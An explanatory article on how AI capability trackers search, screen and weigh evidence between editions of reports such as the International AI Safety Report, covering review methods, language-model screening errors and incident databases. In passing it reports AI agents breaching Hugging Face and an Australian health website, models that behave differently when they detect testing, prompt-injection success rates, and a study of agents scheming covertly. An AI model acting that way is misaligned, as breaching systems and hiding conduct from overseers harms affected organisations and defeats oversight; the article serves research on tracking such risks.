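# How evidence on AI capabilities is gathered, selected and weighed between assessments

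## What capability trackers do between assessments

A capability tracker is a person, group or institution that keeps a running record of what AI systems can do. Some trackers publish periodic assessments, usually once a year, which governments and researchers use as a reference until the next edition. The time from one assessment to the next is an assessment cycle. AI systems change noticeably within months, so an assessment is partly out of date for much of its cycle, and the next edition has to rely on evidence that somebody has collected and sorted in the meantime.

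Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 asked for the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila run its secretariat. Bengio (2025) presented the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025 as the work of 96 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The second edition followed on 3 February 2026, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026). It lists 29 nominating countries, which no longer include the United States.

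Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that a team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry commented on the whole report. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, three of the companies whose models the report assesses, but the writers decided which comments to accept.

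Review on this scale takes weeks or months, and AI keeps advancing in the meantime. Writing on the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced test results showing that its new model, o3, beat every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. The model reached a level on one test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note at the front of the report warning that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

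The second edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, and Bengio and colleagues call it a static snapshot. It lists things that most experts agreed AI could not do, including solving mathematical problems that require novel insight. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks's *AISN #77* (2026), was covering the solution of a longstanding open mathematical problem among the month's AI news. The edition also cites research in which the length of software tasks that AI agents complete with 80% success, measured by how long the tasks take a human, doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a task length that was accurate when the evidence closed is too low by a factor of 3.3 a year later.

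Bengio's team had already tried to shorten the gap between full editions in 2025 by adding Key Updates, which are shorter reports on selected topics. The first, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025), came out in October and covered capabilities and what they mean for risk. According to its foreword, one yearly publication cannot keep pace because significant changes can happen within months, sometimes weeks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *Second Key Update* (2025) followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources still counted two updates on its page *First key update* (2025) when it revised the page in June 2026.

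In 2026 a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, adopted the same arrangement. The UN General Assembly had established the panel, which has 40 experts and includes Bengio as a co-chair. Its *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July 2026, and the next annual report is due to inform a UN meeting in May 2027. Between reports, the panel plans to publish thematic briefs on fast-moving issues. It released the first on 21 September 2026, in an unedited advance version, with the announcement *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

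### Six kinds of evidence

What trackers collect between editions falls into six kinds.

- A paper is a written study that sets out its method and results. In one that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks, although software developers believed the tools were making them more productive.
- A benchmark result is a score on a standard test. Humanity's Last Exam contains more than 2,500 expert-written questions in over 100 subjects. The best models answered about 26% of them correctly by August 2025, while models from early 2024 managed less than 5%, as Bengio and colleagues reported in the first Key Update.
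- A demonstration is a documented case in which an AI system carried out a particular task, usually once or a few times. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, which is gold-medal level.
- An incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system led to harm. The UN panel's first brief concerns one from the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
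- A policy change is a change in law, in government practice or in a company's own rules. Before OpenAI launched its model GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, the US government asked it to limit a preview to "trusted partners" so that there was time for capability assessments, according to Hiscott and colleagues.
- A developer claim is a statement by a company or laboratory that trains AI models about what its own model can or cannot do. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, mention OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out that GPT-5 might help someone create biological weapons.

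One event can belong under several headings. The o3 scores were benchmark results, but they reached the public as a developer's claim about a model that nobody outside the company could yet use. A tracker that files them only as benchmark results omits the fact that OpenAI reported them itself. Even if an independent evaluation, one run by someone other than the developer, had produced the same scores, it would have been a different piece of evidence.

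A benchmark needs a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of marking the answers, so that anyone can compare two models, or this year's models with last year's. Most benchmarks test a narrow range of abilities, so some organisations try to combine evidence across many abilities, as the OECD does in its AI Capability Indicators. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale of model capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

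Trackers mostly care about scores from frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. The date matters because the "frontier models" in a study from early 2024 are far less capable than later ones.

A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, settings and computing power that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. The 2026 edition includes results for a model called s1, which did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when researchers let it compute for longer before answering. A low score may therefore reflect inadequate elicitation, and Bengio and colleagues note that it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, and may behave differently in each.

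### Three questions that evidence can answer

People who argue about whether AI "can" do something often have different questions in mind. A capability tracker has to distinguish three of them.

One well-documented success is enough to show that some AI system can do a task. The Olympiad result showed this for gold-medal mathematics, even though OpenAI's entry was an unreleased experimental model. Showing that no system can do a task takes much more evidence, because a better prompt or a larger computing budget might turn a failure into a success the following week.

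How reliably does it do it? Here a tracker needs many attempts and an honest count of the failures. In the 2026 edition, the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a human just over two hours. For an 80% success rate, the tasks had to be about 25 minutes long. Both figures describe the same systems, and a headline writer who picks one of them can make those systems look about five times more or less able. The number of tries matters just as much. In the Second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues report on prompt injection, an attack that uses specially written inputs to get round a model's safeguards. Attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, that would mean a success rate of only about 7% per try, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is roughly one half. (Real attackers learn from their failures, so independence is a simplification.)

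Surveys, usage records and incident reports can show, though incompletely, whether people are using an AI capability in practice, which laboratory tests cannot. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey on the programming site Stack Overflow in which more than half of professional developers reported using AI tools regularly. The survey doesn't establish whether the tools help, and the 19% slowdown among experienced programmers is a reason to treat use and benefit as separate questions.

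Evidence from experiments can differ a good deal from evidence of real-world use, even for a single ability. In experiments, AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as text written by humans, yet the 2026 edition describes real-world use of AI for manipulation as documented but not widespread. Readers will overestimate how much manipulation is happening now if they look only at the experiments, and underestimate what is possible if they look only at the record of use.

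The six kinds of evidence are not equally useful for answering these questions. Demonstrations help mainly with the first, benchmark results with the second (within the limits of the test), and incidents with the third, though a serious incident may also be the first sign that a system can do something at all. Developer claims can concern any of the three. A policy change shows what a government or company decided, perhaps based on unpublished evidence, but is not direct evidence on any of the questions.

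### From search to update

Capability trackers work in five steps between assessments. They search continuously for new evidence, which is called scouting. They screen, or triage, what they find, deciding what to ignore, watch, read in full or act on at once. They then check what happened: who ran the test, on which model, with what elicitation and how many attempts. Next, they weigh the finding by judging how far it should change their current view, given everything else on file. Finally, they update the record with a date and a reason, or leave it as it was.

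Bengio's note on o3, for example, dealt with an announcement that came after the deadline but was too important to hold for the next edition, so it fell into the category for immediate action. The available details showed that o3 had benefited from more computing power during the test and from improved scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools. There was no public information about how o3 handled open-ended work. Bengio concluded only that the results were evidence that the pace of progress might stay high or even accelerate, and that o3's effects in the world remained unknown. This warning appeared before the chapters, which were left unchanged.

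A tracker's own interests and assumptions can influence triage more than any other step. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) questioned the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They asked why the panel had taken up this incident first, and why it had treated the breach mainly as a failure of the model's alignment rather than of corporate oversight. Better checking would not settle the part of their objection that is about interpretation. But if a tracker records why it picked one case over others, critics can at least dispute those reasons.

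Dated records also help at the updating step. Bengio and colleagues observe that people get used to new capabilities quickly, so something that would have seemed startling a year earlier gets only a brief mention in a product update. This makes it hard to judge accurately how fast capabilities are advancing. An analyst who works from memory will tend to compare a new model with last month's, while a written record lets the analyst compare it with the model of two years ago.

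### Who uses the result, and what errors cost

The International AI Safety Report is intended first for policymakers, then for researchers and the public. They keep using an edition long after its evidence cut-off. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a study from November 2026, cites the February edition with an access date of 21 October, almost eleven months after that cut-off.

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. The UN panel is more pessimistic, warning that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed.

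If trackers miss a development, safeguards and laws remain based on a limit that no longer exists. A false alarm can delay a useful product or lead to a rule that stays in force after the reason for it is gone, and it leaves people with less attention and trust for the next warning. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all accepted the risk of a false alarm. Their tests could neither show nor rule out that new models would help novices build biological weapons, so the companies released the models with extra protections.

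Whether a tracker should follow up a report depends on how likely the report is to be real and how much worse it would be to miss a real development than to chase a false one. If the tracker judges that missing a real one would be nine times as bad, following up is worthwhile whenever the chance that the report is real exceeds one in ten, the point at which the expected harms are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold rises to one in two. A biosecurity official and an economist studying wages will set the ratio quite differently, so one may be right to read an unconfirmed report in full and the other to put the same report on the watch list.

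## Searching for evidence and screening it

A search for everything about AI in medicine returns more studies than anyone can read. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, published between January 2022 and September 2025, or more than three a day. The team needed language models to help review them.

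Most of these studies are irrelevant to any one question. Researchers tested models on exam-style tasks in 1,704 of them and on simulated scenarios in another 1,857. Only 1,048 used data from real patients. Of those, 19 were prospective randomised trials, which assign participants to groups by chance and then follow them, so an analyst looking for trial evidence about patient care can set aside almost all of the studies.

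A tracker has to settle on a specific question before searching. Medical reviewers usually specify the patients, the treatment, the alternative to it and the outcome. For AI capabilities, the equivalents are the models, the task, the people or systems the models are compared with, and the measure of success. Instead of "Are AI agents good at hacking?", which is too vague to search on, a tracker could ask "Can any model released since January 2026 find and exploit an unknown flaw in widely used software without human help?" A question about reliability would also have to specify the number of attempts.

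### Sources, search terms and citations

Medical reviewers rely mainly on bibliographic databases, such as Medline, and on registers of clinical trials. A capability tracker needs a wider range of sources, because much of the evidence never reaches a journal. It comes out in developers' reports on new models, on benchmark leaderboards, in preprints, in government notices and in the news. (Incident reports need filters of their own, since one event can produce hundreds of articles.)

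A database search uses a search string, a set of words and phrases joined by "and", "or" and "not". *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (Lagisz, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice of terms as a balance between sensitivity, the share of relevant items that the search finds, and precision, the share of its results that are relevant. Broad terms find more of the relevant papers but also many irrelevant ones, while narrow terms miss relevant papers that use different words. Searching for "ChatGPT" alone would also bias the evidence towards OpenAI, whose models made up 65.7% of those evaluated in the studies that Chen and colleagues found.

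Precision is easy to estimate. If a searcher checks 100 random results and five are relevant, precision is about 5%. Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because nobody has a list of the papers that the search missed. Lagisz and colleagues recommend collecting a set of papers already known to be relevant and counting how many of them the search string retrieves. If it retrieves 34 out of 40, its sensitivity on that set is 85%, and the six missing papers may suggest terms to add. The estimate will be too high if the set contains only famous papers, which are easy to find, or the papers from which the searcher took the search terms.

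Few reviewers report such a test. Lagisz and colleagues found it mentioned in one of 100 systematic reviews from 2022, drawn from many disciplines, and in one of 100 review plans from Cochrane, an international organisation known for rigorous reviews of health research. Of the 100 published reviews, 44 either did not describe their search or described it too vaguely for anyone to repeat.

Searchers can find work that uses unfamiliar terms by following citations, both backwards through a relevant paper's reference list and forwards through later papers that cite it. This method favours research that other people have noticed. A new result has no citations yet, and a company's announcement may have no reference list.

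### Living systematic reviews

The established method closest to capability tracking is the systematic review, which comes from medicine and gathers and assesses all the research on a question using a method set out in advance. Such reviews go out of date at very different speeds. *Updating a review* (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2024) cites an assessment of 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005. The median review needed updating after 5.5 years, but 23% were out of date within two years, and 7% were already out of date when they were published.

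Reviewers keep a living systematic review up to date by searching repeatedly and adding important new evidence as it appears. Cochrane's guidance (2019) sets three conditions for starting one: the question is a priority for people making decisions, the existing evidence leaves important uncertainty, and new research is likely to change the conclusions. If any of these no longer holds, the team should consider stopping the updates.

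Many questions about AI meet all three conditions, but not permanently. After the results of July 2025, reviewers no longer needed to search for proof that an AI system could reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. Evidence on whether AI helps experienced programmers is still worth searching for regularly, because the tools change and the 19% slowdown in one experiment may not apply to the next generation of tools.

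Cochrane requires searches of the main databases and trial registers every month. Teams can search other sources, such as regulators' websites and journals that someone has to go through by hand, less often, for example every three or six months. In Cochrane's pilot reviews, search specialists spent between 30 minutes and six hours a month processing the results. At least two authors should be available to screen the results. The team records every search and the decision on every item.

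A team that searches for new studies every month doesn't have to update its review every month. It decides beforehand whether to update when new evidence is likely to affect the conclusions or, if it expects a lot of new studies, at fixed intervals such as every four months. Under the first arrangement, if a monthly search finds nothing, the editors record the date of the search. If it finds studies that are unlikely to matter much, the editors tell readers how many are waiting to be added, and the authors have to justify the delay. If it finds a study that is likely to change the findings, the editors announce an update, and the monthly searches continue while the authors write it.

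No numerical threshold determines when a change is large enough to justify an update. Cochrane suggests looking at whether new evidence reverses the direction of an effect, alters the certainty of a finding or reveals a previously unreported serious harm. Cumpston and Flemyng likewise find no consensus on when to update, and leave the decision to the authors' judgement.

Search methods also go out of date, so Cochrane recommends reviewing them every year, or sooner if the field changes. Cumpston and Flemyng say that when a field adopts new terms, reviewers may need to rerun part of the search from the earliest records, because older papers may have used those terms before the search included them. A yearly review is probably too infrequent for AI, where new model names and new words for the same behaviour appear all the time.

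Cochrane developed and piloted its procedure for reviews of medical treatments. A capability tracker follows dozens of questions at once and draws on evidence much less uniform than clinical trials. It can still follow Cochrane in setting search dates in advance, stating what would trigger an update and telling readers the date of the last search.

### Inclusion rules

After a search, the tracker needs written rules for which results to keep. Without them, two people will screen the same results differently, and one person may screen them differently at different times.

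Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, revised the screening rules of seven published reviews to make them easier for language models to apply. They spelled out abbreviations ("CI" can mean continuous integration or confidence interval), split compound rules, and reworded negative rules as positive ones. They looked up definitions of vague terms in the original reviews. They also removed rules that nobody could check from a title and abstract, and otherwise changed as little of the wording as possible. The models then found slightly more of the relevant papers, but the overall effect was modest.

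A specific rule for a tracker, such as "reports results for a model released on or after 1 January 2026", is better than a vague one, such as "rigorous studies of recent models". The rule should use the model's release date rather than the paper's date, because many papers evaluate models that newer ones have already replaced. Screeners should wait until they have the full text to apply a requirement that papers report the number of attempts, because abstracts often leave this out.

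Screening usually takes place in two stages. First, a person or a program reads only titles and abstracts and discards papers that are clearly irrelevant. Then someone applies the rules to the full text of the remaining papers. Someone reading the full text soon notices an irrelevant paper that was kept by mistake, but nobody goes back to a relevant paper that was discarded in the first stage.

### Sensitivity and specificity

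Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a filter works. Sensitivity (also known as recall) is the share of relevant items the filter keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant items it rejects.

Suppose a search returns 10,000 candidates, of which 200 are relevant, and a filter has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 92%. The filter keeps 182 of the relevant items and loses 18. It also lets through 8% of the 9,800 irrelevant ones, which is 784. About four out of five of the remaining 966 items are therefore irrelevant, even though both percentages sound high. This happens because the search returned far more irrelevant items than relevant ones, so even a small share of them outnumbers the relevant items.

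The reduction is still worthwhile. Huotala and colleagues cite an earlier measurement that people take about 89 seconds to screen a paper. At that speed, cutting the candidates from 10,000 to 966 would reduce screening time from 247 hours to 24.

A second filter with the same error rates would reduce the 966 items to about 229, of which roughly 166 would be relevant. The list would contain far fewer irrelevant items, but the two filters together would have lost about 34 of the original 200 relevant ones, because each filter discards some. The first filter should therefore be lenient, and whoever reads the full text should apply the stricter judgement.

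Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide to how well a filter works. In the example, a filter that rejected everything would be 98% accurate but useless. Huotala and colleagues tested models on 34,528 papers from 24 software engineering reviews. Since 88% of the papers did not belong in the reviews, rejecting every paper would have been 88% accurate. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the newer models in the test, reached 87%. *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews*, a study on infections around artificial joints, reports accuracies near 90%, but readers need the sensitivity and specificity as well. It concludes that the models are not yet suitable for independent use.

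### Deciding what to read

Someone still has to decide which items deserve a full reading. Reading costs time whether or not the item turns out to matter. Skipping it costs nothing if it does not matter and a great deal if it does. If *p* is the chance that the item matters, *c* the cost of reading it and *L* the cost of missing it when it matters, then skipping costs *p* × *L* on average. Reading is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, or in other words when

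*p* > *c* / *L*.

If reading an item takes an hour, and missing an important one would lose the equivalent of 50 hours to later corrections and bad advice, the threshold for reading is a 1/50, or 2%, chance that the item is important. The earlier rule for following up a report has a slightly different formula because a false alarm does harm only when the report is wrong.

If reading an item takes one hour and missing one that matters is as bad as losing 50 hours, an item is worth reading when its chance of mattering is above 2%. The 10,000 candidates are exactly at this threshold, because 200 of them matter. Reading them all would take 10,000 hours, and ignoring them all would lose the equivalent of 10,000 hours (200 × 50). The filter keeps a pile in which 19% of items matter, so everything there is worth reading, and only 0.2% of the items it rejects matter. Reading the first pile takes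 966 hours, and discarding the rest loses 18 items that matter, equivalent to another 900 hours. The total of 1,866 hours is less than a fifth of what would be lost by reading or ignoring everything.

The 50-hour figure is a judgement. The rule also assumes that readers always recognise an important item. If they notice only 80% of them, reading is worth less and the threshold rises to 2.5%. A team with 300 hours cannot read 966 items at an hour each, even if each is worth reading, so it has to rank them by expected benefit per hour and stop when the time runs out.

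Estimates of *p* should come from past results where possible. If a tracker has read 200 items from a certain mailing list and six mattered, 3% is a reasonable starting estimate for the next one.

### How language models fail as screeners

Language models are an obvious choice for the first round of screening because they are cheap. Huotala and colleagues paid about $12 per review to screen papers with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The reviews had about 1,400 papers on average, which would take a person about 36 hours to screen.

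However, the models missed many relevant papers. On the full set, DeepSeek V4 Pro missed 53% of them and Qwen 3.6 Plus, another new model, missed 48%. On a smaller sample, GPT-5.5 missed 59% and Claude Opus 4.7 missed 62%, while the much older GPT-4o missed 36%. Claude Opus 4.7 was a stricter filter than GPT-4o, since three quarters of the papers it selected belonged in the reviews, compared with about half for GPT-4o. But strictness is the wrong quality in a first stage. At a 62% miss rate, Claude Opus 4.7 would miss 124 of the 200 relevant items in the earlier example, a loss of 6,200 hours, however few irrelevant ones it let through.

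Results in medicine have been much better. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested Llama 3.1 on five medical reviews. Using titles and abstracts, the model found 90% to 100% of the relevant studies and reduced the human workload by 62% to 97%. The researchers had repeatedly refined their instructions to the models to miss as few relevant studies as possible. Huotala and colleagues used one standard prompt in their main comparison to keep it fair between models.

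Tuning probably explains part of the gap, but the subject of the review also matters. The share of relevant papers that the models missed ranged from 18% in one software engineering review to 85% in another, a wider spread than between any two models. Some of the original rules were also impossible to apply from an abstract, so misunderstanding doesn't account for every missed paper. A sensitivity figure from someone else's review may not hold for reports about AI agents, so a tracker has to test the filter on its own material, with its own rules, and again whenever it changes the model.

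Older tests show that models can differ widely in how they balance keeping relevant papers against rejecting irrelevant ones. Huotala and colleagues summarise a test by Matsui and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-3.5 kept 96% of the relevant papers in a medical review but rejected only 12% of the irrelevant ones, which saved almost no work. GPT-4 kept 88% of the relevant papers and rejected 86% of the rest. GPT-3.5 wrongly excluded papers because it lacked specialist knowledge, while GPT-4 misinterpreted the screening rules.

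A second model could catch relevant items that the first one misses. If each model missed 9% of them independently, and the tracker kept everything that either selected, the pair would miss less than 1%. Thode and colleagues (2025), whose work Huotala and colleagues also summarise, found 99% of relevant papers with two models, though only 27% of the selected papers were relevant. But the models' misses are probably not independent, because models that read the same abstract with the same rules are likely to share some mistakes. The models that Huotala and colleagues tested mostly agreed with each other, with a mean score of 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, although much of that agreement was on papers they rightly rejected.

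People therefore need to check the rejected items, and a small sample gives less reassurance than it seems to. If someone reads 500 random items from the 9,034 that the filter rejected and finds nothing relevant, the true share of relevant items could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 54 items, at 95% confidence. Published tests don't always provide such checks. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues found in *Large language models for systematic reviews* that researchers reported good performance, but rarely with safeguards that others could verify.

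### Estimating what a search missed

A search can miss evidence before any screening takes place. To estimate how much it missed, a tracker can run a second search by a different method and check how much the results overlap. Ecologists count animals this way. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* recounts how the Dane Carl Georg Johannes Petersen used the method in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord, then applies the same formula to deaths at work in Norway.

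Say one search finds 120 relevant items, another finds 90, and 60 appear in both. The first search found 60 of the 90 items in the second, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of everything that exists, then 120 is two thirds of the total, and the total is

120 × 90 / 60 = 180.

Together the searches found 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different items, which leaves an estimated 30 that neither found.

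This formula is slightly biased when the numbers are small. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) recommend a corrected version in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, (121 × 91 / 61) − 1, which gives almost the same total here. Their formula for the uncertainty puts the total between about 161 and 198, so the searches may have missed between about 11 and 48 items.

Spoor and colleagues tried the method on clinical trials in the journal *Diabetic Medicine*. They searched Medline for trials published between 1984 and 1994, and separately searched the journal by hand. They estimated that there were 160 trials in total and that the two searches together had missed about two. The hand search missed trials through human error, while the Medline search missed them because indexers had labelled some articles badly or the abstracts did not describe the type of study. Because these causes were unrelated,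 an article that one search missed had a good chance of turning up in the other.

Two searches for evidence on AI rarely differ so much. If there were 70 more items besides the 180 in the example, and neither search could ever find them, perhaps because they are in a language nobody on the team reads, the counts would still be 120, 90 and 60. The formula would still give 180, although the true total is 250. Less extreme cases also lead to underestimates. If an item in one source is more likely than average to be in the other, the overlap is too large, which makes the first search look more thorough than it is and the estimate too low.

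Such shared blind spots occur even in well-organised medical databases. Ewald et al. (2022) examined 265 references that searches had missed although the databases contained them. Of these, 30% had no abstract, compared with 11% of the references the searches found. The missed references were also more often old. Every search has fewer words to match when an article has no abstract. In AI, two newsletters that follow the same researchers on social media will overlap heavily, and a tracker who compares them will learn little about what both have missed.

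Other mistakes push the estimate up. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* applies the method to patient records and includes reliable matching between the two lists among its conditions. AI results often appear as a preprint, a company blog post and a news story with three different titles, so the tracker can miss matches. If it recognised only 50 of the 60 matches, the estimated total would be 216 instead of 180. Both searches also have to cover the same question and dates, or items outside the scope of one search will look like omissions.

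Shared blind spots are usually the larger problem, so a tracker should treat the estimated number of missing items as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to search further, but an estimate near zero is reassuring only if the two searches could fail for different reasons, as they could for *Diabetic Medicine*.

### Sentinel

Sentinel, a group that tries to anticipate and respond to large-scale catastrophes, screens the news in this way every week. It goes through millions of news items, using language models to make a first selection by priority. Its foresight team then reviews the selected items, assigns probabilities to some possible consequences and publishes a summary in a newsletter. The people behind it include a specialist in AI policy and a forecaster who studied medicine and public health.

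People could not do the first stage themselves. At 89 seconds per item, a million items would take about 620 people a 40-hour week. Headlines are quicker to read than abstracts, but even at five seconds each, a million would take about 35 people a week.

Sentinel's question is much broader than that of a medical review. It looks for events that could be early signs of a global catastrophe, particularly of speculative kinds, and nobody can write complete inclusion rules for such events in advance. Much therefore depends on the forecasters' judgement in the later stages. Readers can check the forecasters' probabilities afterwards. If events the team gave a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, its judgement of the items it selected is sound.

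That does not test the first filter, because an event that the language models discarded never receives a probability. The method of Lagisz and colleagues would work here too. It would involve collecting past events that turned out to be important, finding the earliest news reports of each, and counting how many the filter lets through.

News articles are also more likely than journal articles to have been written to influence the reader. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) shows that planted machine-written articles can shift language models' forecasts, and recommends checking claims against several sources with independent origins. Ten articles that repeat one press release have a single origin, so a tracker should trace each report back to whoever first had the information before counting it as confirmation.

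## Turning incident reports into counted incidents

A single failure of an AI system can produce one report or several hundred. Anyone counting incidents must decide what qualifies as an incident and which reports describe the same one. The organisations that publish counts make these decisions differently, so their totals can differ widely even when they agree on the facts.

### The OECD's definitions

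In May 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. Under its definition, an AI incident is one or more events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes one of these harms, whether directly or indirectly:

- injury or harm to the health of people
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
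- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- damage to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. For example, if a delivery robot swerves across a crowded pavement and misses everyone, the event is a hazard, but it would be an incident if the robot knocked down a pedestrian.

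What counts as a hazard depends largely on how broadly someone reads "plausibly". The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a public website that applies the definitions to the news, listed a warning about AI by the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, as a hazard in December 2026. In November it had listed Google's plan to launch satellites carrying AI chips, in an entry stating that no AI-related harm had occurred. The boundary between hazards and incidents is uncertain too. When bank staff and police in Taiwan stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a scammer who used AI-generated photos, the monitor recorded an incident, although the man lost nothing.

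### From news articles to entries

Language models make nearly all of these decisions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes five steps.

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into events. The monitor retrieves the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
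3. The models repeat the classification for each article, using its own text. The event takes the most common label among its articles, and it drops out if none of them describes an incident or hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm. It works from three articles in different outlets, which the monitor picks by the outlets' national rankings.
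5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it does not, it becomes a new entry.

The third step protects against misleading summaries, but articles that copy the same news agency each count as a separate vote, so agreement among them may mean little. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

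The methodology page gives the monitor's output as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in a summary table, but as an average of 30 in a note beside it. The running total matches the higher figure. The OECD listed about 18,935 entries when the latest ones were dated 10 November 2026, about 19,273 on 21 November and about 19,660 on 5 December. That is about 725 more in 25 days, or 29 a day, though the OECD is also relabelling entries from before November 2024, which could shift the total slightly. Of 53 entries near the top of the list on those three dates, 26 were hazards, so the number of actual incidents is probably nearer 15 a day.

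Some entries are duplicates. On 4 December the monitor listed the same fall in Bitcoin's price twice, under different titles. The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. This seems to have happened with an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health website in June 2026. The monitor listed one incident on 10 November, when the government announced a new regulator in response, and another on 20 November, after a review of the breach. It can therefore count a harm several times, rather than once, if the harm leads to a lawsuit, an inquiry and a new law.

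Entries also differ greatly in size. One covers a single South Korean student who cheated in school exams, and another covers AI-assisted fraud throughout Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. In August the monitor added the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) as one incident, although the entry is about a research project that had counted more than 300 incidents in July.

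### Human editors and a second classification

The AI Incident Database instead relies on members of the public and specialists to submit reports, and on editors to group those about the same event under one incident ID. In *AI Incident Roundup*, the database's editor, Atherton (2026), counted 148 new IDs between May and July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months.

This 36% increase is a poor measure of how much harm AI did in those months, because the editors often add events long after they happened. Of the first 122 IDs in the May-to-July batch, only 41 have an event date in those three months. Others happened years earlier. In one, Google's alert system reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people about an earthquake in Turkey in February 2023.

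The editors' choice of what to research also affects the totals. Reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards through earlier cases. As a result, 15 of the 148 new IDs concern Kosovo. Fourteen are in the category for political influence operations, which is the second largest in the batch with 25 IDs. Without the Kosovo IDs, that category would have 11, the same as the category for chatbots and self-harm or violence. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The clusters do show how many events in a country the database can miss until someone looks for them.

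Press coverage also affects the count over longer periods. TIME reported that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. It attributed part of the rise to greater media attention.

The AI Incident Tracker at MIT uses language models to classify every entry in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk, risk level under the EU's AI Act and severity across 13 kinds of harm. According to MIT, the classifications agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. They make the database much easier to search, but the tracker adds no incidents of its own, so it has the same gaps and clusters as the database. If both show a rise in political deepfakes, that is one piece of evidence, because both rely on the same reports.

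The tracker's charts often show proportions, which are easy to misread because a category's share can fall while its number of incidents rises. MIT reports that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose. If there were 40 capability or robustness failures among 100 incidents in one year and 50 among 200 in a later year, their share would fall from 40% to 25% even though their number rose by a quarter.

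### *Scheming in the wild*

Many failures of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, never reach the news. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for such failures on X, where people post screenshots of what their AI systems have done. The three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded the project.

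They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning that a system hides what it is doing while pursuing something its users or developers do not want. Their count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned. Their definition of an incident, unlike the OECD's, does not require harm.

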